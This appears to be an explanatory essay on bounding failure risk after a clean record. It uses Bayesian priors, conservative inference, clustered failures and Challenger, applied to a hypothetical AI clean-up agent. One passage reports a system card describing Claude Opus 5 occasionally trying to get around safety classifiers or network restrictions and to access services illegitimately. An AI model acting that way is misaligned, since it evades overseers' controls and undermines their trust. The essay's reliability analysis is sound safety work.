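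Mason and colleagues reproduced the general pattern by assuming that people recall three past outcomes at random and choose the option that did better. If an event has a 10% chance of occurring, three recalled outcomes will omit it 73% of the time. An overseer who judged the clean-up command this way would be relying on three runs, even if the log contained 1,000. The students gave a rare outcome somewhat more weight when it was also the largest gain or loss in the task, which Mason and colleagues attribute to memory. This reduced their neglect of rare events but did not remove it.

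Part of the gap may come from whether people are shown the rare outcome. *Humans as intuitive classifiers* describes evidence that people give rare outcomes more weight when these are explicitly presented. An operator could therefore display "may delete live data: up to 0.3% of runs" beside the command's record, instead of "0 failures".

### Machines that forget their failures

Learning systems can have a more severe version of the same problem, because once they learn to avoid failures, they can forget what they learned from earlier ones. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2018, first circulated in 2016), studied this in deep Q-networks, neural networks that learn to predict how much reward each action will eventually bring, often by training on a store of recent experience.

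One of their tests was a simple game in which a player stands on a hill and earns more reward higher up, but dies if they go over the edge. A good player only has to turn back at a certain height. The network learned this quite early, but as training continued, it ended up always moving uphill and kept falling off.

Once the network avoids the edge, its recent experience contains hardly any falls. Training then fits the network to the safe experience that remains, and its predictions about the edge can drift uncorrected. Eventually it goes over the edge again, which adds a few falls to its experience and restores its caution for a while. A larger penalty for falling doesn't solve the problem, because the penalty has no effect once the falls are gone from the stored experience.

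As a remedy, Lipton and colleagues propose a second network, the "fear model", which predicts whether a catastrophe is near. It has its own permanent store of dangerous situations, which make up half of its training examples no matter how rare they have become. In the hill game, every agent with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs. The results were less clear in the Atari game Seaquest, where agents with a fear model scored higher but had about as many catastrophes as those without one.

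Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, found similar forgetting in a different type of learning agent. They used the video game Pong and defined moving the agent's paddle near the bottom of the screen as a catastrophe. At first, a human blocked every such move. Afterward, one agent could make the move but received a penalty larger than anything it could win in a game. It learned to avoid the area most of the time, but never stopped entering it.

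To find out why, they measured how often an agent still attempted the move while an automatic blocker prevented it from succeeding. The agent made 0.012 attempts per game while it was learning and 0.003 when they switched learning off. Also removing the randomness from its choices brought the attempts to zero, but removing it while learning continued did not help. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic move varied between one in a billion and 30%. A streak of safe games played when that probability was low would therefore have been poor evidence of how safe the agent would be a few updates later.

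These were small networks playing simple games, and an agent whose weights stay fixed while it works can't forget in this way. But language models go through reinforcement learning before release, and some of the methods used have a related limitation. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained small language models on their puzzles with GRPO, in which a model makes a group of attempts at the same problem and learns from how each attempt compares with the group's average. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, none differs from the average, and the model learns nothing from the group.

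In their experiments, this made it hard for the models to learn a useful action that they rarely tried, which was switching from the key to the hammer after two failures. When the switch occurred in at most 1 of 232 such decisions in the games used to build the models, none of 90 training runs learned it. Training cut the small probability that the models originally gave the switch by a quarter to a half, because the key usually worked and kept earning rewards. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch at the 1-in-232 level. The models had at most 85 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the exact thresholds may not carry over to larger models.

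If an operator trained the clean-up agent with this method in groups of 16 attempts, and each attempt had a 0.3% chance of destroying a needed file, about 95% of the groups would contain no such loss. If the reward depended only on avoiding losses, the model would learn nothing from those groups, however many there were. The operator would have to count the clean runs outside the model and calculate the ceiling from that count.

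## How much should prior belief count when no failure has been seen?

An agent estimating the chance of failure on its next run must start from some belief about p, the failure probability. When the record contains no failures, different starting beliefs can lead to very different estimates.

### Updating a beta prior

Statisticians usually express beliefs about a failure probability as a beta distribution. Its density at each value of p is proportional to

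p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

where a and b are positive numbers that the assessor chooses. The mean is a/(a + b). As Winkler and colleagues explain, the beliefs in Beta(a, b) are roughly those of someone who has already seen a failures in a + b trials.

Bayes' theorem updates the prior by multiplying this density by the probability of the record at each value of p. For n clean runs that probability is (1 − p)^n, so the multiplication adds n to the second exponent. Beta(a, b) therefore becomes Beta(a, b + n), and the chance that the next run fails is the new mean, a/(a + b + n).

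The uniform prior, which treats every value of p as equally likely, is Beta(1, 1), so after 1,000 clean runs the chance that the next run fails is 1 in 1,002. This is an example of the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the 18th century. He used it to calculate the odds that the sun will rise tomorrow, which came to about 1.8 million to one after 5,000 years of daily sunrises. He added that anyone who understood why the sun rises should be far more confident. The clean-up agent may also have information that a count of runs leaves out, such as which folders the command can reach.

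### Priors that are meant to express ignorance

The uniform prior is one way to represent knowing nothing about p. Another common choice is the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), and some statisticians use Beta(0, 0), which puts all the weight at 0 and 1. The table shows what several priors imply after 1,000 clean runs. The last row uses an informed prior, for someone who expected about one failure per 1,000 runs.

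| Prior | Chance that the next run fails | 95% sure that p is below |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 1 in 1,002 | 0.30% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5), Jeffreys | 1 in 2,002 | 0.19% |
| Beta(0.01, 0.01) | 1 in 100,002 | 0.0003% |
| Beta(1, 999), informed | 1 in 2,000 | 0.15% |

The first two priors give estimates that differ by a factor of two because a is the whole numerator and clean runs never change it. Even after a million clean runs, the uniform prior would give twice the risk that the Jeffreys prior gives. Failures would soon narrow the gap. If 10 of the 1,000 runs had failed, the two priors would give 1.10% and 1.05%.

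Most medical trials have events to count, so the choice of prior often matters little. *Is convalescent plasma futile in COVID-19?* uses vague, optimistic, skeptical and pessimistic priors to reanalyse a trial with 11,558 patients. The estimated probability that the treatment had any benefit stayed between 62% and 65%.

Winkler and colleagues conclude that an analysis of a zero count can't be objective if equally respectable "noninformative" priors give such different results. They also doubt that anyone holds the beliefs these priors express. All three symmetric priors in the table put half their weight on values of p above 50%, and an operator who believed that about the clean-up command would not have let the agent run it.

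### What an informed prior adds

Winkler and colleagues use the radiologists' contrast agent to show how much an informed prior can change the estimated risk. The rule of three put the upper limit on the new agent's risk at 1.8%, while the old agent's known risk was 0.15%. Suppose a doctor had expected the two agents to be about equally risky, and had been 95% sure that the new agent's risk was less than five times the old one's. The prior Beta(0.042, 27.96) fits both judgments. Updating it on 167 patients without a reaction gives a 0.022% chance that the next patient has one, and the doctor can be 95% sure that the risk is below 0.11%.

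That limit is 16 times lower than the rule of three's, but the doctor's two judgments don't account for all of the difference. When a is as small as 0.042, a beta distribution puts most of its probability very close to zero. This one gives a probability of about two-thirds, before anyone has received the new agent, that its risk is below one in a million. A doctor who only meant "probably much like the old one" might not accept that. Beta(1, 666) has the same mean without so much probability near zero, and it gives a limit of 0.36% after the same 167 patients. When Winkler and colleagues kept the mean at 0.15% and varied the strength of the prior, the limit changed substantially but never rose above 0.4%. The doctor's knowledge of the old agent therefore justifies a limit far below 1.8%, but whether it is 0.11% or 0.36% depends on details that few doctors could supply.

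An operator who builds a prior for the clean-up command should check for the same problem. One simple test is to work out what the fitted curve implies about values of p that nobody discussed, such as one in a million.

### Should estimates be cautious or candid?

Winkler and colleagues argue that it is better to be candid than conservative. Their main example is the positive test result of Casey, the newborn in the screening program. Their prior for the test's false-positive rate was Beta(1, 999), which about 13,000 correct negatives updated to Beta(1, 13,999), with a mean of 1 in 14,000. They also estimated that the disorder affects one newborn in 250,000 and that the test detects 99.9% of cases. Casey's probability of having the disorder would be 0.053 using the mean false-positive rate, 0.018 using the rule-of-three ceiling, and 1 using the observed rate of zero.

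Winkler and colleagues therefore recommend putting everything one knows into the prior and keeping the whole posterior distribution, because different decisions depend on different parts of it. A cautious operator can then give more weight to a failure when making the decision. For example, suppose the clean-up command could destroy a database worth $1 million, and a fresh backup costs $1,000. The informed prior in the table gives an expected loss of $500 on the next run, so the backup isn't worth its price to an operator who only cares about average losses. An operator who dreads losing the database can still justify paying for the backup without exaggerating p.

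The letters from Browne and Eddings defend methods that need no prior. Eddings doubted that a probability distribution can represent ignorance, but he agreed that decisions call for realistic priors. Winkler and colleagues replied that people usually have to make a decision, and that few readers can mentally combine a prior with the data. In their view, researchers should therefore commit to a prior, report the result, and show how other reasonable priors would change it.

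In *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson suggest 2/(5n) as a single best estimate of the risk after n runs without a failure. This approximates the estimate that keeps the largest expected error as small as possible. For 1,000 runs it gives 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500. They point out that a ceiling is a poor tool for comparing two procedures, and that combining several ceilings makes the result even more pessimistic. In one of their examples, a hospital had two incidents with about 500 feeding tubes, a rate of 0.4%. After a radiologist began checking each tube, the next 125 had no known complications. The rule of three gives a ceiling of 2.4%, which is higher than the earlier rate and so can't show an improvement. The new formula gives 0.32%, which they interpret as a reduction in risk.

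That interpretation goes too far. Even if the radiologist made no difference, there would be a 61% chance of seeing no complications in 125 tubes. Using the formula also amounts to choosing a prior, since 2/(5n) is almost exactly the estimate that a beta prior with a = 0.4 gives after a long record without failures. The estimate is sensible to use when a calculation needs a number, but it is weak evidence that anything has improved.

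A more serious objection to candor is that experts' beliefs may be unreliable. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) note in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* that people judge probabilities well mainly when they make many predictions and soon learn the outcomes, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert on critical software sees few products and rarely learns the true failure probability of a reliable one. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly wrong even a thorough and costly safety assessment can be.

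### Believing that the command is faultless

Under a beta prior, a clean record can't show that p might be exactly zero, because no record can raise the probability of a value that starts with none. An assessor who thinks the command might be faultless has to add a lump of probability at p = 0. Medical statisticians do something similar when they reserve a lump of probability for a treatment having no effect, an approach that *Bayesian interpretation of p values in clinical trials* calls "lump and smear".

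Let π be the initial belief that the command is faultless, and L the probability that a faulty command would produce the clean record. A faultless command is certain to produce it, so the updated belief is

π / (π + (1 − π) × L)

Everything therefore depends on how a faulty command would behave. The table starts from a belief of 50% and adds 1,000 clean runs.

| If the command is faulty, p is | L | Belief that it is faultless |
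|---|---|---|
| equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 99.996% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 36.8% | 73.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90.5% | 52.5% |

The 99.9% in the first row comes mostly from the assumption about faulty commands. Under a uniform distribution of failure rates, 99% of faulty commands would destroy a needed file in more than 1% of their runs. A thousand clean runs rule out almost all of those commands, but are only weak evidence against a fault that occurs once in 10,000 runs. If the operator fears that kind of fault, raising belief in the command's safety from 50% to 99.9% would take about 69,000 clean runs.

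A record thus tests only for faults that cause failures often enough to have appeared in it. Software engineers have a related idea, testability, which Bertolino and Strigini (1996) define in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* as how likely a faulty program is to fail during testing. When testability is high, tests without failures are strong evidence that there are no faults. An operator could raise the testability of the clean-up command by running it on copies of disks with awkward contents, such as live data in a folder called "temp". But Strigini and Povyakalo caution that one usually can't show that every fault would cause failures at some minimum rate.

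The initial 50% also needs support. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the Risk due to Software Faults*, describe two situations in which even a belief above 90% might be plausible. In one, the program is extremely simple, perhaps comparing a sensor reading with a threshold, and people have checked it very carefully. In the other, the claim covers only certain dangerous behaviors, and a formal proof or rigorous checks rule those out. A claim that the clean-up command can't touch anything outside a scratch folder would be of this second kind. To put a number on such a belief, one would want to know how often similar programs turned out to have faults after passing similar checks, but organizations seldom collect those statistics. Even a correct proof applies to an abstract model of the program, so it can't guarantee what a physical computer will do.

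Testing is still useful to someone who is almost sure that a program has no faults, because that belief doesn't indicate how unreliable the program would be if it had one. The guidance software of the Ariane 5 rocket had a defect that was certain to cause the loss of the mission. Bertolino and Strigini point out that a single realistic test is enough to reveal such a "perfectly unreliable" program.

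### Skeptical priors

A standard way to build doubt into a clinical trial analysis is to use a skeptical prior, which represents the beliefs of someone who doesn't expect a new treatment to work very well. *Understanding Bayesian analysis of clinical trials* describes it as a distribution centered on "no treatment effect" and narrow enough to make a large benefit or harm improbable. The statistician David Spiegelhalter and his colleagues derive one by allowing only a small chance, such as 5%, that the effect is as large as the researchers hope. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a non-binding draft guidance for drug companies, also has a section on skeptical priors.

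The idea can be applied to failure probabilities with a beta distribution. *A Bayesian re-assessment of two Phase II trials of gemcitabine* uses one for the share of cancer patients who respond to a drug. The distribution's mean is a response rate too low to be interesting, and it gives a 5% chance that the true rate exceeds the researchers' target.

For the clean-up command, a skeptic might expect a failure in 1% of runs and give only a 5% chance that p is below 0.1%. A Beta(1.36, 135) prior roughly matches both judgments. After 1,000 clean runs, this skeptic puts the chance of failure on the next run at 0.12% and is 53% sure that p is below 0.1%. Someone who started from the uniform prior would be 63% sure. The two levels of confidence are close because the skeptic's prior carries about as much weight as 136 runs, far fewer than the 1,000 in the record.

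A stronger skeptical prior would take a longer record without failures to overcome, which is a drawback if the skeptic is wrong. *Developing a Bayesian hierarchical model for a prospective individual patient data meta-analysis* reports on a skeptical prior that gave a 95% probability to odds ratios between 0.5 and 2, where 1 means no effect. With that prior, the model's estimates of the overall effect did not adequately match the process that generated the data. *Meta-analysis of randomized phase II trials to inform subsequent phase III decisions* warns against skeptical priors that rest on no evidence, and recommends using clinical advice or the results of similar treatments. To set a prior for a clean-up script, an operator could look up how often other such scripts have destroyed needed files.

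A prior can also look skeptical and still lead to overconfidence. Strigini and Povyakalo give the extreme case of an assessor who believes that the software is either faultless or certain to fail every time. If the assessor considers both equally likely, the first run has a 50% chance of failing, which sounds very pessimistic. But after one clean run, the assessor must conclude that the software is faultless. The uniform alternative in the previous table has a milder form of this defect. The prior that leads to the most cautious conclusion is one that the record can't easily refute, and which prior that is depends on the length of the record.

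### Conservative Bayesian inference

In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only the few beliefs they can defend. From all the priors that fit those beliefs, they then use the one that gives the most pessimistic conclusion about safety after taking the record into account.

In the version that Bishop and colleagues published in 2011, the assessor states only that p is no higher than some value y, with confidence 1 − x. The remaining doubt, x, could lie anywhere above y. Before any runs, the worst case puts all of the confidence at p = y and all of the doubt at p = 1. The chance of failure on the next run is then x + y − xy, which can never be lower than x. To treat that chance as 1 in 1,000, an assessor who chose y = 1 in 10,000 would need to be 99.91% confident that p is no higher than y.

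A single clean run rules out p = 1, so the doubt has to move. Bishop and colleagues prove that the worst prior still has just two points, with the confidence at y and the doubt at a higher value, z. After n clean runs, the chance that the next one fails is

[(1 − x) × y × (1 − y)^n + x × z × (1 − z)^n] / [(1 − x) × (1 − y)^n + x × (1 − z)^n]

and the method picks the z that makes this as large as possible. If z is too high, the clean record makes it incredible. If z is too close to y, it adds little risk. Suppose the operator of the clean-up command is 90% confident that p is at most 1 in 2,000. After 1,000 clean runs, the worst z is about 0.15%, or 1 in 650. A command with that failure probability has a 21% chance of producing the record, so the worst suspicion is of a fault that could quite easily have stayed hidden.

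These are the worst-case chances of failure on the next run when y is 1 in 2,000.

| Clean runs | 90% confident in y | 99% confident in y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 1.05% |
| 10 | 0.42% | 0.085% |
| 100 | 0.089% | 0.054% |
| 1,000 | 0.054% | 0.050% |

The method guarantees that no prior consistent with the stated belief gives a higher chance of failure than the value in the table. An operator can therefore use 0.054% in calculations about the next run without specifying the rest of the prior. The guarantee fails if the 90% confidence was unjustified, someone missed a failure, or the runs were not independent.

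It also applies only to the question the operator asked. Suppose the operator states only a 50% belief that the command is faultless. If the question is how likely the next run is to fail, the worst case after 1,000 clean runs is that a faulty command would fail about 1 run in 780, which gives a chance of about 0.028%. If the question is whether the command is faultless, the worst case is a fault so rare that 1,000 clean runs are no evidence against it, and the belief stays at 50%. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes this kind of conservatism as relative, not absolute. The method partly answers the problem with Casey's test, where caution about the false-positive rate made the diagnosis less cautious, because someone using the method would look for the worst case of the diagnosis itself.

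### Is the worst case too pessimistic to use?

The last row of the table shows the method's main weakness. The worst-case answer never falls below y, however many clean runs follow, because the method puts all of the operator's confidence exactly at y. After a billion clean runs, it would still allow a failure probability of 1 in 2,000. Bishop and colleagues concede that this is too conservative to represent what a real expert believes.

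Bishop and colleagues consider two remedies. The expert could state a second belief, about some value well below y, but people are very poor at judging such small probabilities. The expert could instead state a probability that the system has no faults at all, which they think would be easier. If the clean-up operator splits the 90% confidence into a 50% chance that the command is faultless and a 40% chance that p is above zero but no higher than 1 in 2,000, the worst case after 1,000 clean runs drops from 0.054% to 0.019%, and it keeps falling towards zero as clean runs continue.

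Salako and Muhammad extend the method to any number of stated beliefs, each giving the probability that p lies in a certain interval. The worst prior then puts all of each interval's probability at a single point, usually one end of the interval. As the intervals become narrower and more numerous, the result approaches that of an ordinary Bayesian analysis with a complete prior.

When a prior is specified over only a few intervals, a cautious analysis can require many more clean demands. Salako and Muhammad ask how many clean demands a safety system needs before an assessor can be 99% sure that it will handle the next 46. With a uniform prior, the answer is 4,602. They then keep only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of p: below one in a million, between that and 1 in 10,000, and higher. The worst prior that fits those probabilities requires 46,861 demands. Both priors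 give each range the same probability, so the tenfold difference comes entirely from how the uniform prior spreads probability within the ranges, which nobody may have had a reason to choose.

Salako and Muhammad reject the complaint that such results are "too" conservative. In their view, a useless answer shows that the evidence is too weak to exclude an unfavorable possibility. *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, a thesis on the same family of methods, suggests that very conservative results can warn engineers and regulators about bolder claims based on looser reasoning. This is a good defense of using the method to check someone else's optimism. It is a less convincing reason to base every decision on the worst case, since an operator who did so might turn down many safe actions.

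An operator can also use the method to decide which evidence to look for next. Suppose the operator is 90% confident that p is at most 1 in 2,000, including a 10% chance that the command is faultless. After 1,000 clean runs, the worst-case chance of failure on the next run is 0.044%. Another 1,000 clean runs would lower it only to about 0.039%. If an inspection of the file permissions instead justified raising the 10% to 50%, the worst-case chance would fall to 0.019% with no further runs.

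## When does a long safe record mislead?

The bounds so far require that the runs are independent, p stays the same, and someone notices every failure. When one of these conditions doesn't hold, the record can look just as clean, and more runs often won't expose the problem.

### Failures that come in clusters

The circumstances that make a command fail tend to last. A team that keeps live data in a folder called "temp" probably does so on all its servers, so an agent that deletes temp folders would destroy data on one server after another. It might then work for other teams for months without a loss. Over several years, the agent could fail in 1% of its runs even though most stretches of 1,000 runs contained no failures.

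Salako and Zhao represent this with a model that the statistician J. Klotz published in 1973. Besides p, it needs one more number, r, which is the chance that a run fails if the run before it failed. In the long run, clusters of failures must begin as often as they end. They end in a share p × (1 − r) of all runs, and only a run that follows a success can begin one. So the chance that a run fails after a success is

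(1 − r) × p / (1 − p)

A record of n clean runs needs one success to start and then n − 1 successes that each follow a success. Its probability is

(1 − p) × [1 − (1 − r) × p / (1 − p)]^(n − 1)

If r equals p, one failure makes the next no more likely, and the formula reduces to the familiar (1 − p)^n.

Suppose p is 0.01 and r is 0.99. Failures then come in clusters of 100 on average, with about 9,900 clean runs between clusters. The probability of this command completing 1,000 runs without a failure is about 0.895, compared with 0.00004 if its failures were independent.

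| Chance that a failure follows a failure (r) | Chance that a command with p = 1% passes 1,000 runs | 95% ceiling on p after 1,000 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same as p (independent) | 0.004% | 0.30% |
| 50% | 0.6% | 0.59% |
| 90% | 36% | 2.9% |
| 99% | 89.5% | 22% |

When p is small, the ceiling is roughly 3/n times the average cluster length, 1/(1 − r). The operator can't measure that length from a record without failures, so they have to consider what would cause a failure and how long the cause would last. Suppose the 1,000 runs were 25 nightly batches of 40 servers, each batch was built from one template, and the servers in a batch always succeed or fail together. The operator then has 25 trials, and the ceiling is 11%. Picking servers at random from the whole fleet avoids most of this clustering, because neighboring runs then have little in common.

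### How more clean runs can lower confidence

Few operators could give a value for r, and Salako and Zhao's method does not require one. The assessor states a full prior for p, but only separate probabilities that successive outcomes are positively correlated and that they are negatively correlated. Conservative Bayesian inference then finds the lowest confidence, consistent with these beliefs, that p does not exceed a given limit.

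In the plotted example, the limit is 1 in 10,000, the target for a backup protection system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station. Three assessors all expect an average failure probability of 1 in 10,000, and start out 60%, 63% and 83% confident that the system meets the limit. Each also gives a 5% chance to positive correlation and 5% to negative. At first, their worst-case confidence stays close to the figure they would get by assuming independence. But as the system passes more tests without a failure, the independence figure rises towards 100%, while worst-case confidence rises more slowly, peaks, and then falls towards zero.

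Doubt about positive correlation causes the whole decline, while doubt about negative correlation has no visible effect. Salako and Zhao prove that any doubt about positive correlation, however small, eventually causes the decline.

A simplified version with the clean-up command shows why. Suppose its operator wants p to be below 1 in 5,000 and considers three possibilities:

- a 75% chance that the command fails independently in 1 run in 10,000
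- a 20% chance that it fails independently in 1 run in 1,000
- a 5% chance that p is 1 in 1,000 but failures cluster completely, so that the first run settles the outcome of every later one

| Clean runs | Confidence that p is below 1 in 5,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 1,000 | 85% |
| 3,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 85% |
| 30,000 | 43% |
| 100,000 | 0.07% |

The first few thousand clean runs are mainly evidence against the command that fails independently in 1 run in 1,000. After that, the record starts to look too good for any of the three commands. We would expect even the best of them to fail about ten times in 100,000 runs, whereas the completely clustered command has a 99.9% chance of never failing, however many times it runs.

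For an agent deciding about its next run, this result is less alarming than it looks. In the completely clustered case, a run that follows a success never fails, so the operator can lose confidence in the limit and still have good reason to expect the next run to succeed. The danger is that whatever has been producing the successes may stop. Salako and Zhao mention two such causes, tests that are too easy and a checker that misses failures, and neither would prevent failures once the command was cleaning more difficult disks.

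Confidence also falls to zero only if the operator has ruled out a faultless command. If the operator gave 10 of the 75 percentage points to the possibility that p is exactly zero, confidence would settle at 67%. Salako and Zhao report preliminary results consistent with this.

They also note that the Klotz model applies the same dependence to every pair of successive runs. It therefore can't represent a software update, or failures that recur at certain times or places, as they might for an aircraft that meets bad weather on particular routes. A clean-up command that was dangerous only at the end of each quarter, when accountants leave working files in temporary folders, would need a different model.

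### What counts as the same action?

Suppose 900 of the 1,000 clean runs were on web servers, 80 on test machines and 20 on database servers, and the disk now filling up belongs to a database server. If all 1,000 runs count as the same action, the ceiling is 0.3%. If only the 20 runs on database servers count, it is 14%. Any event belongs to many groups, and the groups can have very different records. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

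Each ceiling is correct for its own group. Suppose the command destroys needed data in 10% of its runs on database servers and never anywhere else. There is then a 12% chance that none of those 20 runs destroys needed data. Across the fleet, p is 0.2%, which is below the fleet's ceiling. If the company then assigns the agent to the database team full time, p rises to 10%.

The operator should group past runs by the factors that could cause a failure. For a clean-up command, those probably include who stores data on the machine and which folders the command can reach, but probably not the brand of disk. The operator should choose the groups before looking at the record, because someone who can regroup the runs afterwards can usually find a group that makes the command look safer.

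NASA had an argument of this kind before it lost the space shuttle Challenger and its crew in January 1986. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, described it in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report. The range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of all previous solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that special care might bring the rate a little below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that these were unmanned rockets, and that with a crew aboard the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

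The officials had a point in treating crewed rockets as a separate class, since engineers take more care over them. But that class had a far shorter record. The shuttle had completed 24 missions, which show only that the chance of losing one on a given mission was probably below about 12%. Neither class's record could support management's estimate of 1 in 100,000.

Conditions can also change within a class of actions that seemed uniform. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. The American Institute of Physics, drawing on the Challenger commission's report, recounted that O-ring problems were appearing regularly by 1985 and that the rings had eroded severely during one launch at 53 °F. The boosters' manufacturer tested the effect of temperature and found that the rings lost their resilience in the cold. Challenger's last launch took place in colder weather than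 any earlier shuttle launch, so even a spotless record would have been weak evidence that it was safe.

An operator can sometimes count experience under one set of conditions as an equivalent amount under another. NASA planned to run the shuttle's engines at 109% of rated power, but previous flights had mostly used 104%. Engineers judged that turbine blades took about twice as long to crack at 104%, so they counted each second at that setting as half a second at 109%. Feynman noted that nobody had studied the uncertainty this added. An operator could similarly count a run on a nearly empty disk as a tenth of a run, but the ceiling would then be only as reliable as that guess.

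### Carrying evidence across an update

Changing the system causes the same problem as changing its surroundings. The usual statistical advice is to discard the old record and start again, since p may be different. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) look for an alternative in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, because developers update self-driving cars so often that repeating a large test for each version would be too expensive.

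More failure-free operation of an old version can lower worst-case confidence in a new one. This can happen even when the developer, expecting the update to be an improvement, states a probability that the new version is at least as safe as the old. In an example the paper reproduces from earlier work, worst-case confidence in the new version rose until the old one had handled about 500 million demands without failure, and then fell. By that stage the old version was almost certainly excellent. The worst-case prior had placed the remaining probability, that the new version was less safe, on the case where the old version is excellent and the new one just misses its limit, and each further success made that case more likely.

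The decline disappears if the developer can defend the stronger belief that the new version is at least as safe as the old one with probability φ, whatever the old version's failure probability is. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues call this "unconditional improvement". Adding an independent safeguard usually justifies this belief. For example, if the clean-up command gains a check that skips any file opened in the past week, and the check has no bugs, the command can lose a needed file only where the old one would have lost one too.

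Let b be the limit on p, m the number of clean runs of the new version, and ε a stricter limit that each version has some stated chance of meeting. As the old record grows without end, worst-case confidence that the new version is within the limit approaches

φ(1 − ε)^m / [φ(1 − ε)^m + (1 − φ)(1 − b)^m]

Before the new version has run, m is zero and the expression equals φ. An operator who is 95% sure that the new check does no harm can therefore be at most 95% confident in the new command from the old record, even if the old command never failed in a billion runs. If b is 1 in 1,000 and ε is 1 in 10,000, that confidence rises to 98% after 1,000 clean runs of the new command. An operator with no old record, who began 70% confident that the new command met the stricter limit, would reach only 85% after the same 1,000 runs.

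The formula applies only when the old record is unlimited, and Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues left shorter records to later work. They also warn that a change made to improve performance gives no reason to expect better safety. Replacing the clean-up agent's language model is such a change. The new model might make fewer mistakes on average and still misread a folder name that the old one read correctly, so the operator would struggle to justify a high φ.

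Risk can also rise with each update. The AI commentator thezvi argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that this is happening across AI development, and that the lack of a large disaster so far only modestly offsets it. If he is right that risk is rising, the arithmetic supports his conclusion. If the 1,000 runs came from ten successive versions of the agent, with 100 runs each, and p doubled with every version, the last few versions would provide nearly all of the useful evidence. The ceiling on the current version's p would be 1.5%, five times the figure for an unchanging agent.

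### Failures that nobody noticed

If the operator notices only a share d of failures, a record of n runs with no reported failure limits d × p, where p is the chance of failure per run. The ceiling on p is then about 3/(n × d). For 1,000 runs, it is 0.6% if the operator notices half of all losses and 3% if the operator notices a tenth. An operator who has no idea what d is can't put a ceiling on p. More runs don't help, because a checker that can't recognize a certain kind of loss will miss it every time. The operator could estimate d by staging losses on copies of real disks and counting how many the checker reports.

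Delay in noticing failures has a similar effect. If the 1,000 runs took place evenly over fifty weeks, and owners can take up to twenty weeks to notice that a file is missing, only the first 600 runs have had enough time for any failure to be noticed. The ceiling on the failure rate is 0.5% until the later runs have also had twenty weeks.

Monitoring in real use can find failures that are too rare for a test of ordinary length to catch. The AI company Anthropic monitored its Claude Opus 5 model during internal use before releasing it in July 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes occasional attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. At that rate, a tester who examined 1,000 completions would have at least a 90% chance of finding none. The monitoring also found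 no malicious actions and no evasion of oversight, but this result is harder to interpret because the monitoring would have missed any successful evasion.

### Near misses recorded as successes

Before the Challenger accident, NASA engineers found that hot gas had eroded the O-rings or blown past them on several flights. Those flights all returned safely, and officials treated them as evidence that flying with eroded rings was safe. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

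In one case, erosion had reached a third of the radius of a space shuttle O-ring. An experiment had shown that a ring failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all, so any erosion meant that something nobody understood was happening. The erosion also varied from flight to flight and from joint to joint, so nobody had grounds to assume the next case would stay within a third of the radius.

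Feynman found the same gradual loosening in the rules for the shuttle's main engines. The Federal Aviation Administration counts a crack in a turbine blade as a failure, because a cracked blade may later break. Some at NASA proposed to count only a completely fractured blade. By that definition no engine had ever failed, although about two-thirds of the blade sets that ran for more than 1,375 seconds in tests had cracks. NASA had set its limit at 1,375 seconds because that was when inspectors first found a crack. But the previous inspection, at 1,100 seconds, had found none, so the crack could have formed at any time in between, and later experiments produced cracks at 1,150 seconds.

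If cracks always grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them, a cracked blade can reasonably be treated as only a maintenance problem. Feynman accepted that cracks might grow this slowly, but he objected to the evidence, which was three engines that had run for a long time with a few cracked blades and had not lost a blade.

The clean-up agent's log could contain the same kind of warning. Suppose that in 8 of the 1,000 runs the agent tried to delete a customer's file and failed only because another program had the file open. All 8 count as clean, but each one proves that the command isn't faultless. The operator must therefore give up any belief that it is, and the previous section showed that this belief can greatly lower the estimated risk. Near misses also happen often enough to help estimate p before any data is lost. If the operator thinks that one attempt in ten would have found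 the file closed, the 8 near misses suggest that p is about 0.08%.

### Restarted counts and missing records

If the count restarts after every failure, a long clean record will eventually occur by chance. When p, the chance of failure per run, is 0.3%, each attempt to reach 1,000 clean runs has about a 5% chance of succeeding, and twenty attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one success.

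Suppose the clean streak comes on the eleventh attempt. The full record would typically contain 10 failures in about 3,800 runs, which gives an estimate of 0.26% and a ceiling of about 0.44%. The streak alone gives an estimate of zero and a ceiling of 0.30%, which is about equal to this command's true failure rate.

Operators seldom do this openly. More often, they start a new count after each repair, but if the repairs don't fix the real cause, each new version is just another attempt. One safeguard is to require a longer streak after more restarts. To keep the overall chance of wrongly passing such a command at 5% over twenty attempts, the required streak has to be about 2,000 runs without a failure.

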